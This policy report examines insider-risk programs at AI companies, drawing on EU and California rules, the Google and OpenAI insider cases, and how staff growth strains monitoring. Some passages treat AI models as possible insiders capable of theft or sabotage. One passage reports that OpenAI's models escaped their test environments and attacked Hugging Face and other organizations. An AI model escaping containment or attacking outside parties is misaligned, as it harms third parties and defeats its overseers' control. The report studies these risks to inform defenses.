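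Two sets of rules call for more than AI developers have volunteered. The European Union published its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025, and developers can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, companies should state which attackers their defenses are meant to stop, including insiders. The chapter recommends background checks on employees and contractors who could reach unreleased model weights, and training in how to recognize and report insider threats. The code also counts theft or sabotage by AI models as an insider threat. Some researchers want government programs to do the same. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), for example, argues that models can pose the same risks as staff.

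The chapter's section on risk culture comes closer to measuring trust than CISA's evaluation form. Signs of a healthy culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns and know how, and reporting channels that people use. Companies should remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year and must not retaliate against people who take reasonable concerns to the authorities. These provisions cover large-scale risks from AI models, so a company could follow them closely and still treat an employee suspected of a leak unfairly. The public may not see the survey results, because companies report mainly to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

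California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's safety rules. The company must update the employee who made the report every month, which is much more often than the EU's whistleblower directive requires. It must also share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with those accused in the report.

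The channel covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A recruiter who learned of such a danger would have to rely on other channels and laws. The channel is also for complaints about the company, so an engineer who sees a colleague copying model weights would normally report it to the hub.

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that covers how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer by "internal or external parties". The framework therefore has to cover insiders, but companies can remove trade secrets and security details from the published version.

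### Audits and the White House accord

Outside audits could check what companies don't publish. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND report, studied seven security regimes in American industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They then compared four approaches for AI:

| Approach | How someone checks compliance | Expected security |
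|---|---|---|
| Standards set by law | Audits, inspections, government penetration tests, and reports from protected whistleblowers | High |
| Approval to sell to the federal government | Outside audits, vulnerability scans and incident reports | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Outside audits, vulnerability scans and incident reports | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | No formal check | Low |

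The ratings are expert judgments. Stricter approaches also cost companies more. The list includes whistleblower reports only for the first approach, which is a weakness in the other two because an employee may know that nobody follows the written procedure, while an outside auditor sees what the company chooses to show.

Under the fourth approach, Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to the government's personnel vetting programs. This might help catch applicants who use false identities, since private background checks can't search intelligence files. It would also expose engineers who never wanted a security clearance to questions about their debts and foreign relatives. Many AI researchers aren't US citizens and generally couldn't get a full clearance, so a company that relied on this vetting might lose good people it had no particular reason to distrust.

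The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 29, 2026, may lead to audits sooner. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know what those auditors should check at a minimum.

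It isn't yet clear whether the audits or the standards will cover insider risk. "Internal controls" could easily include who can copy a model's weights and who reviews the logs. The term is less likely to include how the company treats people it wrongly suspects, unless somebody asks. The standards could also require auditors to review closed insider cases and publish how many had a recorded approval for every search.

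## Insider cases at Google and OpenAI

Court papers and press reports on three recent cases show more about how AI companies handle insiders than job ads do. A jury convicted a Google engineer of stealing trade secrets, and an OpenAI engineer awaits trial for allegedly hiding a recorder in a conference room. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, who deny that they mishandled information. These cases can't be used to calculate a success rate, because undetected thefts and concerns that managers settle quietly don't become public.

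### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding wrote software for the data centers where Google trains AI models. In March 2024, a federal grand jury indicted him on four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Prosecutors later added charges of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. The timeline below combines the indictment with the trial evidence summarized in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026):

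| Date | What Ding did | What Google knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account | Didn't notice |
| 2022 and 2023 | Negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, then founded his own company | Didn't know |
| November 24, 2023 | Presented his company to investors in Beijing | Didn't know until late December |
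| December 2, 2023 | Uploaded more files while in China | Detected the upload |
| December 4, 6 and 8, 2023 | Had a colleague scan his badge at his US office | Had badge records that showed him at work |
| December 8, 2023 | Told an investigator he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them | Let him keep his job and his access |
| December 26, 2023 | Resigned | Learned of the Beijing presentation three days later, cut off his access and found the earlier uploads |

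According to the indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account on Google's own cloud service. Software that tracks sensitive files often looks for the original file or its label, and the PDFs were probably new files without labels. Uploads to Google's own service may also have attracted less attention at Google than uploads to a rival's would have.

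Google discovered the first upload about 19 months after Ding made it. His timing doesn't fit Trzeciak's pattern of theft within 30 days of resigning, because he took most of the files at least eight months before he left. If Google had checked only his last month of activity, it would have found the December files and missed the rest.

Google's investigator spoke to Ding within a week of the December upload. That was a reasonable first step, but Google seems to have searched his older activity only three weeks later, after it heard about the Beijing presentation. An earlier search would have cast serious doubt on his story, or helped to clear him if it had been true. Instead, after signing the statement about deleting files, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

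The badge scans gave Google another chance to catch him. Its door records put him in the United States on days when he was in China, and his network connection may well have shown his real location. A hub that compared the two records could have asked him about the discrepancy, which would have been a much better question than why he had kept some files.

The colleague who scanned Ding's badge had the clearest evidence that something was wrong, though not necessarily evidence of theft. Ding may have presented the request as a small favor to hide a long trip from his manager. The indictment charges only Ding. Badge sharing belongs on the short list of acts that staff must report, and a company should treat a prompt admission of it as leniently as a prompt admission of lending a login.

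In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that a judge overturned part of the verdict on August 20. The judge acquitted Ding of the espionage charges because the evidence didn't prove that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The trade secret convictions stood, although the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If that description is right, Google's defenses look worse, because a disorganized thief went unnoticed for more than a year and a half.

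Each trade secret count carries up to ten years in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over the theft, including the company he founded and an investment firm that backs Chinese startups.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. On November 6, 2026, he pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. No court has tested the evidence at trial, and the timeline below is the prosecutors' account. It comes mainly from the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged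 Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which adds details the BBC took from the complaint.

| Date in 2026 | Allegation or event |
|---|---|
| August 17 to September 16 | Alfozan asks a workplace software tool where executives and outside partners hold their meetings. |
| September 24 to 30 | Someone uses his wife's chatbot account to ask how to build, hide and encrypt a recorder. |
| About September 28 | He plugs a recorder wrapped in toilet paper into the back of a television in an executive conference room. |
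| September 30 | OpenAI finds the recorder and afterwards contacts the FBI. |
| October 5 | Cameras film him looking behind the television. Security staff find a similar recorder in a bag with his wallet and ID. |
| October 9 | OpenAI fires him and the FBI arrests him. |

An OpenAI team that searches rooms for hidden surveillance devices found the recorder during a sweep, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026). A sweep has an advantage over most insider-risk monitoring because it examines a room without putting any employee under suspicion. It also works when coworkers have noticed nothing.

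Other signals existed before September 30. Cameras had filmed Alfozan on several dates near the conference room, which he had no authority to enter, and the software tool had a record of his questions. An alert on such questions would mostly flag innocent people, because new employees and executive assistants routinely ask where meetings are, even though Alfozan's questions look suspicious in a complaint that lists them next to a hidden recorder. A lock that admits only approved staff would have been a better defense, and would have given OpenAI a record of anyone who tried the door.

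If the chatbot prompts came from a private account belonging to Alfozan's wife, OpenAI could not have monitored them. Prosecutors link that account to Alfozan through identifiers it shared with his own account. They also say some prompts included the recorder's MAC address, a code that identifies network hardware. If they prove this in court, it would strongly tie the account to the device, but they would still have to show who typed the prompts.

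The events of October 5 are harder to judge. OpenAI told Fortune that it put Alfozan on leave, took his work equipment and restricted his access to its systems and to parts of the office. It did this sometime between September 30 and October 9, and it isn't clear whether he looked behind the television before or after that. Forlini calls his return to the room a continued breakdown in security. That may be right, but OpenAI was also coordinating the date of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. Cutting off a suspect's access on the first day protects the company, but waiting may produce better evidence. A company should decide in advance who can approve a delay and which rooms and systems it will protect in the meantime.

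The recording may also have gone on for longer than the two days between the alleged installation and the sweep. Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). Some could be meetings he attended. If they came from a hidden device, either it was there for weeks or there was an earlier one that nobody found. Prosecutors also allege that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). OpenAI said in October that it had no indications of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the later allegations, because that statement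 didn't cover product plans or strategy discussions.

The most serious disagreement is about Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes a Justice Department memo that cites frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted Alfozan to join an AI project there. Alfozan allegedly replied that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock vested. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12, at the start of his parental leave. After his arrest, a Saudi military official allegedly booked Alfozan's family a flight out of the country. Alfozan's lawyer says that the official is a brother-in-law of Alfozan's wife and that she left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal.

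The judge first ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk, but on November 24 agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defense says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors say their investigation isn't finished. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) notes that the complaint doesn't allege spying. Jury selection is due to begin on January 20, 2027.

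### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The day after the sweep, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers: Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. It reached this conclusion after an internal investigation. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

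In an October 8 open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council, the researchers denied mishandling anything. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes their concern that messages about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate in ways that, until last week," were integral to working there. They also accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI replied the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

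Outside groups test AI models for dangerous abilities, so sharing some information is a normal part of safety research. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, asks what the firings mean for independent testing. Both sides could be partly right if the researchers thought ordinary collaboration covered what they shared but OpenAI's written rules did not allow it. The researchers may instead have knowingly broken a clear rule, or OpenAI may have enforced a vague one against people it found inconvenient.

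An outsider choosing between these explanations would most need to know the wording of the rule, what material the researchers shared, and how OpenAI had treated other staff who did the same thing. It would also matter whether the three had seen the evidence and could respond to it before they lost their jobs. An independent reviewer could examine all of this and publish a conclusion without revealing the confidential material.

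Whistleblower law may offer little protection to an employee who sends a document to a private research group, even if the employee sincerely wants to make AI safer. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who take serious safety concerns to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act, but a private research group is neither.

The evidence that the firings affected other staff is thin. Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reports the researchers' warning that the firings may have a "chilling" effect, but this is their own account. They know their former colleagues well, but they are in a dispute with the company, and the people who contact them after a dismissal are probably the most sympathetic or the most worried. OpenAI's statement about its motives doesn't address the warning, because staff can be afraid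 even if the company had a good reason to fire someone.

The fear is plausible, since employees in other workplaces often stay silent because they expect a harsh response. OpenAI could survey staff anonymously and count how often they ask for permission to share something with an outside group. A drop in sharing would be hard to interpret on its own, since it could mean fewer leaks, less legitimate collaboration, or both.

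### What coworkers could have reported

Technical checks gave the companies an early clue in both the Ding and recorder cases, but neither was enough. Google learned the scale of Ding's copying only after it heard about the Beijing presentation. OpenAI still had to work out who had planted the recorder, and it says its own AI models helped.

Prosecutors describe no early warning from a coworker in either case, though there may have been one. Without guessing at anyone's motives, a coworker could have reported the badge scans and the presence of an engineer in or near a room he had no permission to enter. Reports about travel or family would have been much less useful, since both men could easily have looked like the many other engineers with relatives abroad.

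The dismissals may affect whether coworkers report such things in future. OpenAI's staff heard about the dismissals and the recorder within two weeks of each other. After the recorder case, an engineer may be more willing to report someone loitering outside an executive's meeting. But the engineer may be less willing to mention that a teammate sent test results to an outside evaluator if the teammate seems likely to be fired for it. The engineer may also stop asking whether such sharing is allowed, because asking could prompt an investigation.

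OpenAI could reduce this fear by giving staff a short list of what they may share with outside testers, what needs approval and who gives it. Questions about the list should go to someone outside the hub, and asking one should never be enough to open a case. When it talks to staff, the company should also distinguish hiding a recorder from sending a document to a safety group. Both involve confidential information, but employees who hear them described as the same threat may decide it is safest to say nothing about either.

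Companies need a separate rule for personal phones, because a safety researcher's phone may hold messages to a lawyer, regulator or journalist, and the names of colleagues who share the researcher's concerns. Before any investigation, a company should tell staff whether it will ever ask to examine a personal phone and whether they can refuse without penalty. If an employee agrees to a search, an outside lawyer should look only for material relevant to the written allegation and keep everything else from the company. Without these limits, one search could expose many people who had reported nothing and broken no rules.

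## Running a program in a fast-growing AI company

Much of an insider-risk program depends on people knowing each other. Managers have to notice when someone changes, and coworkers are more willing to report a concern to a security officer they know. When a company doubles in size in a year, most of its staff are too new for their managers to notice a change in them, or to know a security officer themselves.

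### How many staff are new

Suppose a company starts the year with 1,000 staff, loses 150 of them and ends the year with 2,000. Only 850 of the original staff remain, so the other 1,150 joined during the year:

1,150 / 2,000 = 57.5%

About 58% of staff therefore have less than a year's tenure. More generally, if a share *a* of the original staff leaves and the company grows by a share *g*, newcomers make up 1 − (1 − *a*) / (1 + *g*) of the staff at the end of the year. With 15% leaving, the formula gives:

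| Growth in a year | Staff with under a year's tenure |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 100% | 58% |
| 200% | 72% |

The formula assumes that everyone who left was there at the start of the year. If 50 of the 150 were newcomers who quit within months, the 58% falls to 55%.

Leading AI companies have grown at close to this rate. OpenAI had 4,500 staff in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026). Tetley's *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (2026) explains that the reason was competition from companies such as Anthropic and Google. If OpenAI met that plan and nobody left, 44% of its staff would have joined since March.

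Anthropic's revenue gives a rough estimate of its headcount. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*) and $16.8 billion in the third quarter (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Dividing this nine-month total by $6.6 million gives about 5,000 people. The true number is probably a little higher, because Fried's figure uses twelve months of revenue.

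Pasricha reports in *Pro Weekly* that in one year, apparently 2023, Anthropic grew from 85 staff to 300, OpenAI from 375 to 770, and the model developer Cohere from 150 to 275. If the year is right, Anthropic's staff has since doubled about four times, or roughly once every eight months.

The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates Anthropic's median tenure at about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). He is an outsider, but his estimate is plausible, because the invented company would have a median tenure of about ten months if it hired at a steady pace all year.

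### What growth does to each part of a program

With one manager for every ten people, the invented company needs 200 managers instead of 100. If 15 of the original managers leave, 115 of the 200 are new to the job. If managers and employees are equally likely to be newcomers to the company, the chance that an employee and their manager have both been there for a year is only 0.425 × 0.425, or about 18%. Some of those pairs will have started working together in the last month, too recently for the manager to tell whether the employee has become quieter.

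When an employee changes managers, a half-hour handover between the employee and both managers would help. They could discuss current work, agreed hours or leave, and any unsettled dispute. The employee should decide whether to mention health or family.

Shared norms also weaken, because newcomers copy whoever sits next to them, and that person may be nearly as new. The company could hold a weekly session for about 22 newcomers with someone from the hub and someone from HR. Newcomers would learn the rules and know two people they could call.

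Access lists tend to grow faster than the staff. A new engineer often gets "the same access as" a colleague, who may have changed teams twice and kept the old permissions. In that case, the new engineer can open three teams' files but needs only one team's. If access to sensitive files expires every 90 days unless someone renews it, permissions that everyone has forgotten about will lapse.

The hub's caseload can grow faster than the staff too. Suppose its screen flags 2% of established employees a year but 4% of newcomers, who don't know the rules yet and have no past behavior for the software to compare. A company of 1,000 established employees would have 20 flags a year. After the company doubles, the total is:

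(0.02 × 850) + (0.04 × 1,150) = 17 + 46 = 63

The staff has doubled, but the number of flags has tripled. At ten hours per case, the hub needs 630 hours a year instead of 200. The 4% is invented, but a hub could easily measure its own figure.

In a case that Uber settled in 2017, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had built an automated system in December 2014 to monitor staff access to customers' data, but hadn't designed or staffed it to cover thousands of employees and contractors. Uber allegedly stopped using the system within a year, and for months afterwards didn't follow up promptly on alerts about possible misuse. A growing company should add analysts before it adds detection rules, because alerts help only if someone reads them.

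When a company grows quickly, few people remember how it punished the last person who shared a password, so penalties become inconsistent unless someone keeps a record. Newcomers may have just moved to a new city and need counseling more than most, but they are the least likely to know that the company offers it. Growth also makes incident counts and survey results harder to compare over time. If incidents rise from four to six while the staff doubles, the rate per employee has fallen by a quarter. A staff survey taken a year after the last one will mostly reach different people, so the company should report newcomers' answers separately.

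### Staff warnings about OpenAI's security

Reuters reported in November 2026 that OpenAI employees had warned about the company's security for years. Five people familiar with the company described concerns that staff had taken to top leaders and the board, some before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to the version of the report that AsiaOne carried. Much of the worry was about access. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone who could read the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

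Leaving code open to all staff gets riskier as a company grows. The same rule that exposes each project to 50 people, most of whom know each other, will expose it to thousands once the company reaches that size. The repository's size and complexity may also once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material.

Three sources told Reuters that researchers' changes to internal testing tools didn't always get a regular security review, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI: Reuters reveals internal security alerts* (2026).

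OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states. It said it has restricted access to sensitive work, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and keeps no model weights in the shared repository. It said it now also reviews the testing tools periodically. One person told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers in August 2026 to improve its security infrastructure. On November 2, the day before the Reuters story, OpenAI announced a security sprint with outside researchers from Cathedral Systems, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

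The Reuters account mostly describes what employees thought of the response. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. They may have been right, but an executive can take a warning seriously and still decide that something else is more urgent.

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in Business Standard, has better evidence because its reporters saw the emails. Two employees told top executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols. Months later, its models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI startup Hugging Face and other organizations. OpenAI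 says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to a summary in The Straits Times' article of the same title (2026).

These accounts can't show how often OpenAI acts on warnings, because employees whose warnings led to fixes have little reason to call a reporter. No one has shown that the access problems led to a theft or to the recorder in the conference room. But the emails show a weakness in how the company handled one warning. The people who answered it were under pressure to meet the release date, and their answer was about that date.

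A company could require any executive who turns down a security warning to record the reason, the risk the company is accepting and a review date, and to send a copy to a board committee. The executive could still say no, and sometimes should, since no company can fix everything its staff worry about, but the employee would at least get an answer with a reason. This matters to an insider-risk program because an employee who concludes that leaders don't care who can read the code has little reason to report a colleague who is reading more of it than they should.

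### Conditions common in AI companies

Researchers are used to reading each other's work and discussing unfinished ideas, so unusual reading is a poor warning sign. A curious engineer and a thief may both open files from ten projects. Limiting access keeps most people away from the most sensitive files, and it makes an attempt to open them without permission a much better warning sign.

Intense competition for staff makes other supposed warning signs useless. Talking to a recruiter or interviewing at a rival is normal, so a program that treats it as disloyal will flag much of the research department. Departures deserve more attention. The invented company loses about three people a week, and CERT's finding about theft within 30 days of resigning is a reason to check each person's last month. But Linwei Ding took most of the files he stole from Google long before his last month there. A company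 could check the last 30 days for most people who leave and the last full year for the few who could copy model weights.

Large equity stakes can both help and hurt an insider-risk program. Franzen's figures imply that stock-based pay and noncash charitable contributions cost Anthropic about $2.3 billion in the first half of 2026, since excluding them turns an operating loss of $693 million into an adjusted profit of $1.62 billion. Employees with valuable shares have reason to protect the company's secrets and are harder to bribe. But an innocent person who loses a job over a mistaken suspicion may also lose unvested shares worth more than years of salary. Coworkers know this, so they may be even slower to report anyone. A company should let shares keep vesting during an investigation and restore any forfeited shares after a successful appeal.

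Equity also divides the staff. People who joined two years apart can do the same job and end up with very different fortunes, as Kedrosky also notes. Some will resent this, and contractors usually get no shares. A stock-market listing can let employees sell shares they have earned, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* pointed out before the company listed. When many colleagues suddenly become rich, "unexplained wealth" is no longer useful to report.

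Contractors can easily fall outside the program. Their managers work for another firm, they may not have access to the AI company's counseling service, and nobody may notice when their project ends. The contract should specify who investigates a concern, who offers help and when access stops. The AI company should also let contractors use its reporting channels, since they may see things that employees don't.

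Many people join AI companies because of strong moral views about the technology. According to Fried, Anthropic wants every investor to know that its product poses existential risks to humanity. A company that says this will attract staff who believe it, and some of them will object when a product ships sooner than they think is safe. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's prospectus downplays both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. An employee who agrees with him may feel that the company has changed since they joined, and CERT links this sort of unmet expectation to disgruntlement.

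Even so, a program shouldn't count moral objections as a warning sign. Where many employees have them, it would flag many innocent people, and others would learn to keep their doubts private. Managers can reduce employees' disappointment by being honest in job interviews about how the company makes release decisions, and by explaining those decisions afterwards.

### Does security slow research?

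Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. A company that believes this is under real pressure to avoid even a month's delay.

Security takes time. If a login check takes each of 1,000 people ten minutes a day, the company loses the work of 21 full-time employees. Limits on reading code waste time less visibly, because a researcher who can't see another team's work may spend a month repeating it.

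The opposite claim is that controls are easier to add early. Separating sensitive code is much easier with 30 engineers than with 1,000 whose tools all depend on the old arrangement. OpenAI's reassignment of a quarter of its production engineers suggests how disruptive adding controls late can be, though the figure comes from one person, and some of those engineers may have been dealing with new threats that no early control would have stopped. Early controls can also be wasted if a startup drops the product they guard six months later, or goes out of business before anyone wants to steal from it.

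Whether a control is worth adding early depends on how much it interrupts staff. Storing model weights separately, naming an owner for each sensitive project and setting expiry dates on access are worth doing early because they take a little work to set up and add almost no daily work for most staff. A control that interrupts everyone takes up more staff time with every new hire, so starting it early saves little. A company should reserve such controls for the assets that need them and measure how long honest people wait. If an engineer usually gets approval within an hour, the delay is probably tolerable, but if it takes a week, people will start sharing logins.

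It's harder to know how much speed a company should give up, because nobody has published a good estimate of how much a typical insider-risk program slows research or how much theft it prevents. The escape of OpenAI's models shows that moving quickly can also do harm, although it doesn't prove that the monitoring the two employees wanted would have prevented the escape.

### A program for 100, 1,000 and 5,000 staff

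CISA, CERT and RAND recommend many of the steps in the table below, but the headcounts and owners are this report's inferences. Steps marked "Inference" in the last column are also this report's judgment, based on the evidence about reporting, fairness and growth.

| Staff | Step | Owner | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | List the critical assets and who can reach them | Head of engineering | CISA and CERT guidance |
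| 100 | Limit who can reach model weights | Head of engineering | RAND guidance |
| 100 | Log every copy of the weights | Head of engineering | Inference |
| 100 | Plan dismissals with IT, including when access ends | HR | CISA guidance |
| 100 | Offer counseling | HR | CISA guidance |
| 100 | Write a short list of acts that staff must report | Chief operating officer | Inference |
| 1,000 | Set up a hub with members from several departments | Program manager | CISA guidance |
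| 1,000 | Write a charter and rules for handling cases | Program manager, with a lawyer | Trzeciak's advice |
| 1,000 | Train managers | HR | CISA guidance |
| 1,000 | Make sensitive access expire every 90 days | Owner of each asset | Inference |
| 5,000 | Put investigation and support under different executives | Chief executive | Inference |
| 5,000 | Have someone independent check the hub's own staff | Internal audit | Task force guidance |
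| 5,000 | Publish yearly outcomes to staff | Program manager | Inference |

#### About 100 staff

A screen that flags 2% of people would produce about two cases a year, so the company doesn't need a full-time investigator. The chief operating officer can work with the heads of HR and IT to handle a concern, and call an outside lawyer before anyone searches an employee's files. Reports about a founder should go to a board member who doesn't work at the company.

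The company can hire outside firms for nearly everything else, including background checks, counseling, laptop examinations and a psychologist for emergencies. Several startups could share a psychologist or a reporting hotline, as long as each company's records stay separate. The company should maintain the list of critical assets and make disciplinary decisions itself, because an outside firm won't know which research matters or how the company handled the last case.

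Even at this size, a company should keep employee support separate from investigations. An outside counseling provider makes this easy, because the counselor has no reason to discuss a client with the chief operating officer.

#### About 1,000 staff

The company needs a full-time program manager by the time it has 1,000 employees. A company that doubles every year takes about six months to grow from 700 to 1,000 employees, and finding a good candidate may take that long, so it should start looking at around 700. The rest of the hub can be part-time members from other departments, and an outside firm can handle unusual technical work.

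The program manager should first write the rules for handling cases. Monitoring of ordinary staff can wait until those rules exist and someone has time to read the alerts, but the company should keep logging access to the model weights throughout.

By this size, the company should also have one person investigate an employee and someone else choose the penalty. It may have to do this sooner if its only HR manager is handling both an employee's complaint about their boss and the boss's referral of that employee.

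#### About 5,000 staff

If the company is still growing fast and newcomers trigger twice as many flags, the hub can expect about 160 flags a year. At ten hours each, handling them would take roughly one person's full working year, not counting training, tests or reviews. The hub should have at least two analysts so that one can check the other's conclusions.

The executive in charge of investigations shouldn't also control the budget for counseling and manager training. Investigations are usually more urgent, so an executive under pressure will tend to take money from those programs to fund them. With separate budgets, the chief executive would at least have to approve the transfer.

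The company can use outside firms for audits, hotlines and rare skills. Its own staff should handle everyday cases because they would know, for example, that an engineer is copying 60 gigabytes as part of a planned move to a new data center.

A company that reaches 5,000 employees with no program should find out this week who can copy the weights, revoke that access for everyone who doesn't need it, and then tell staff where they can get confidential help. It should take these steps first rather than work through the table in order. It can write the charter while it looks for a program manager.
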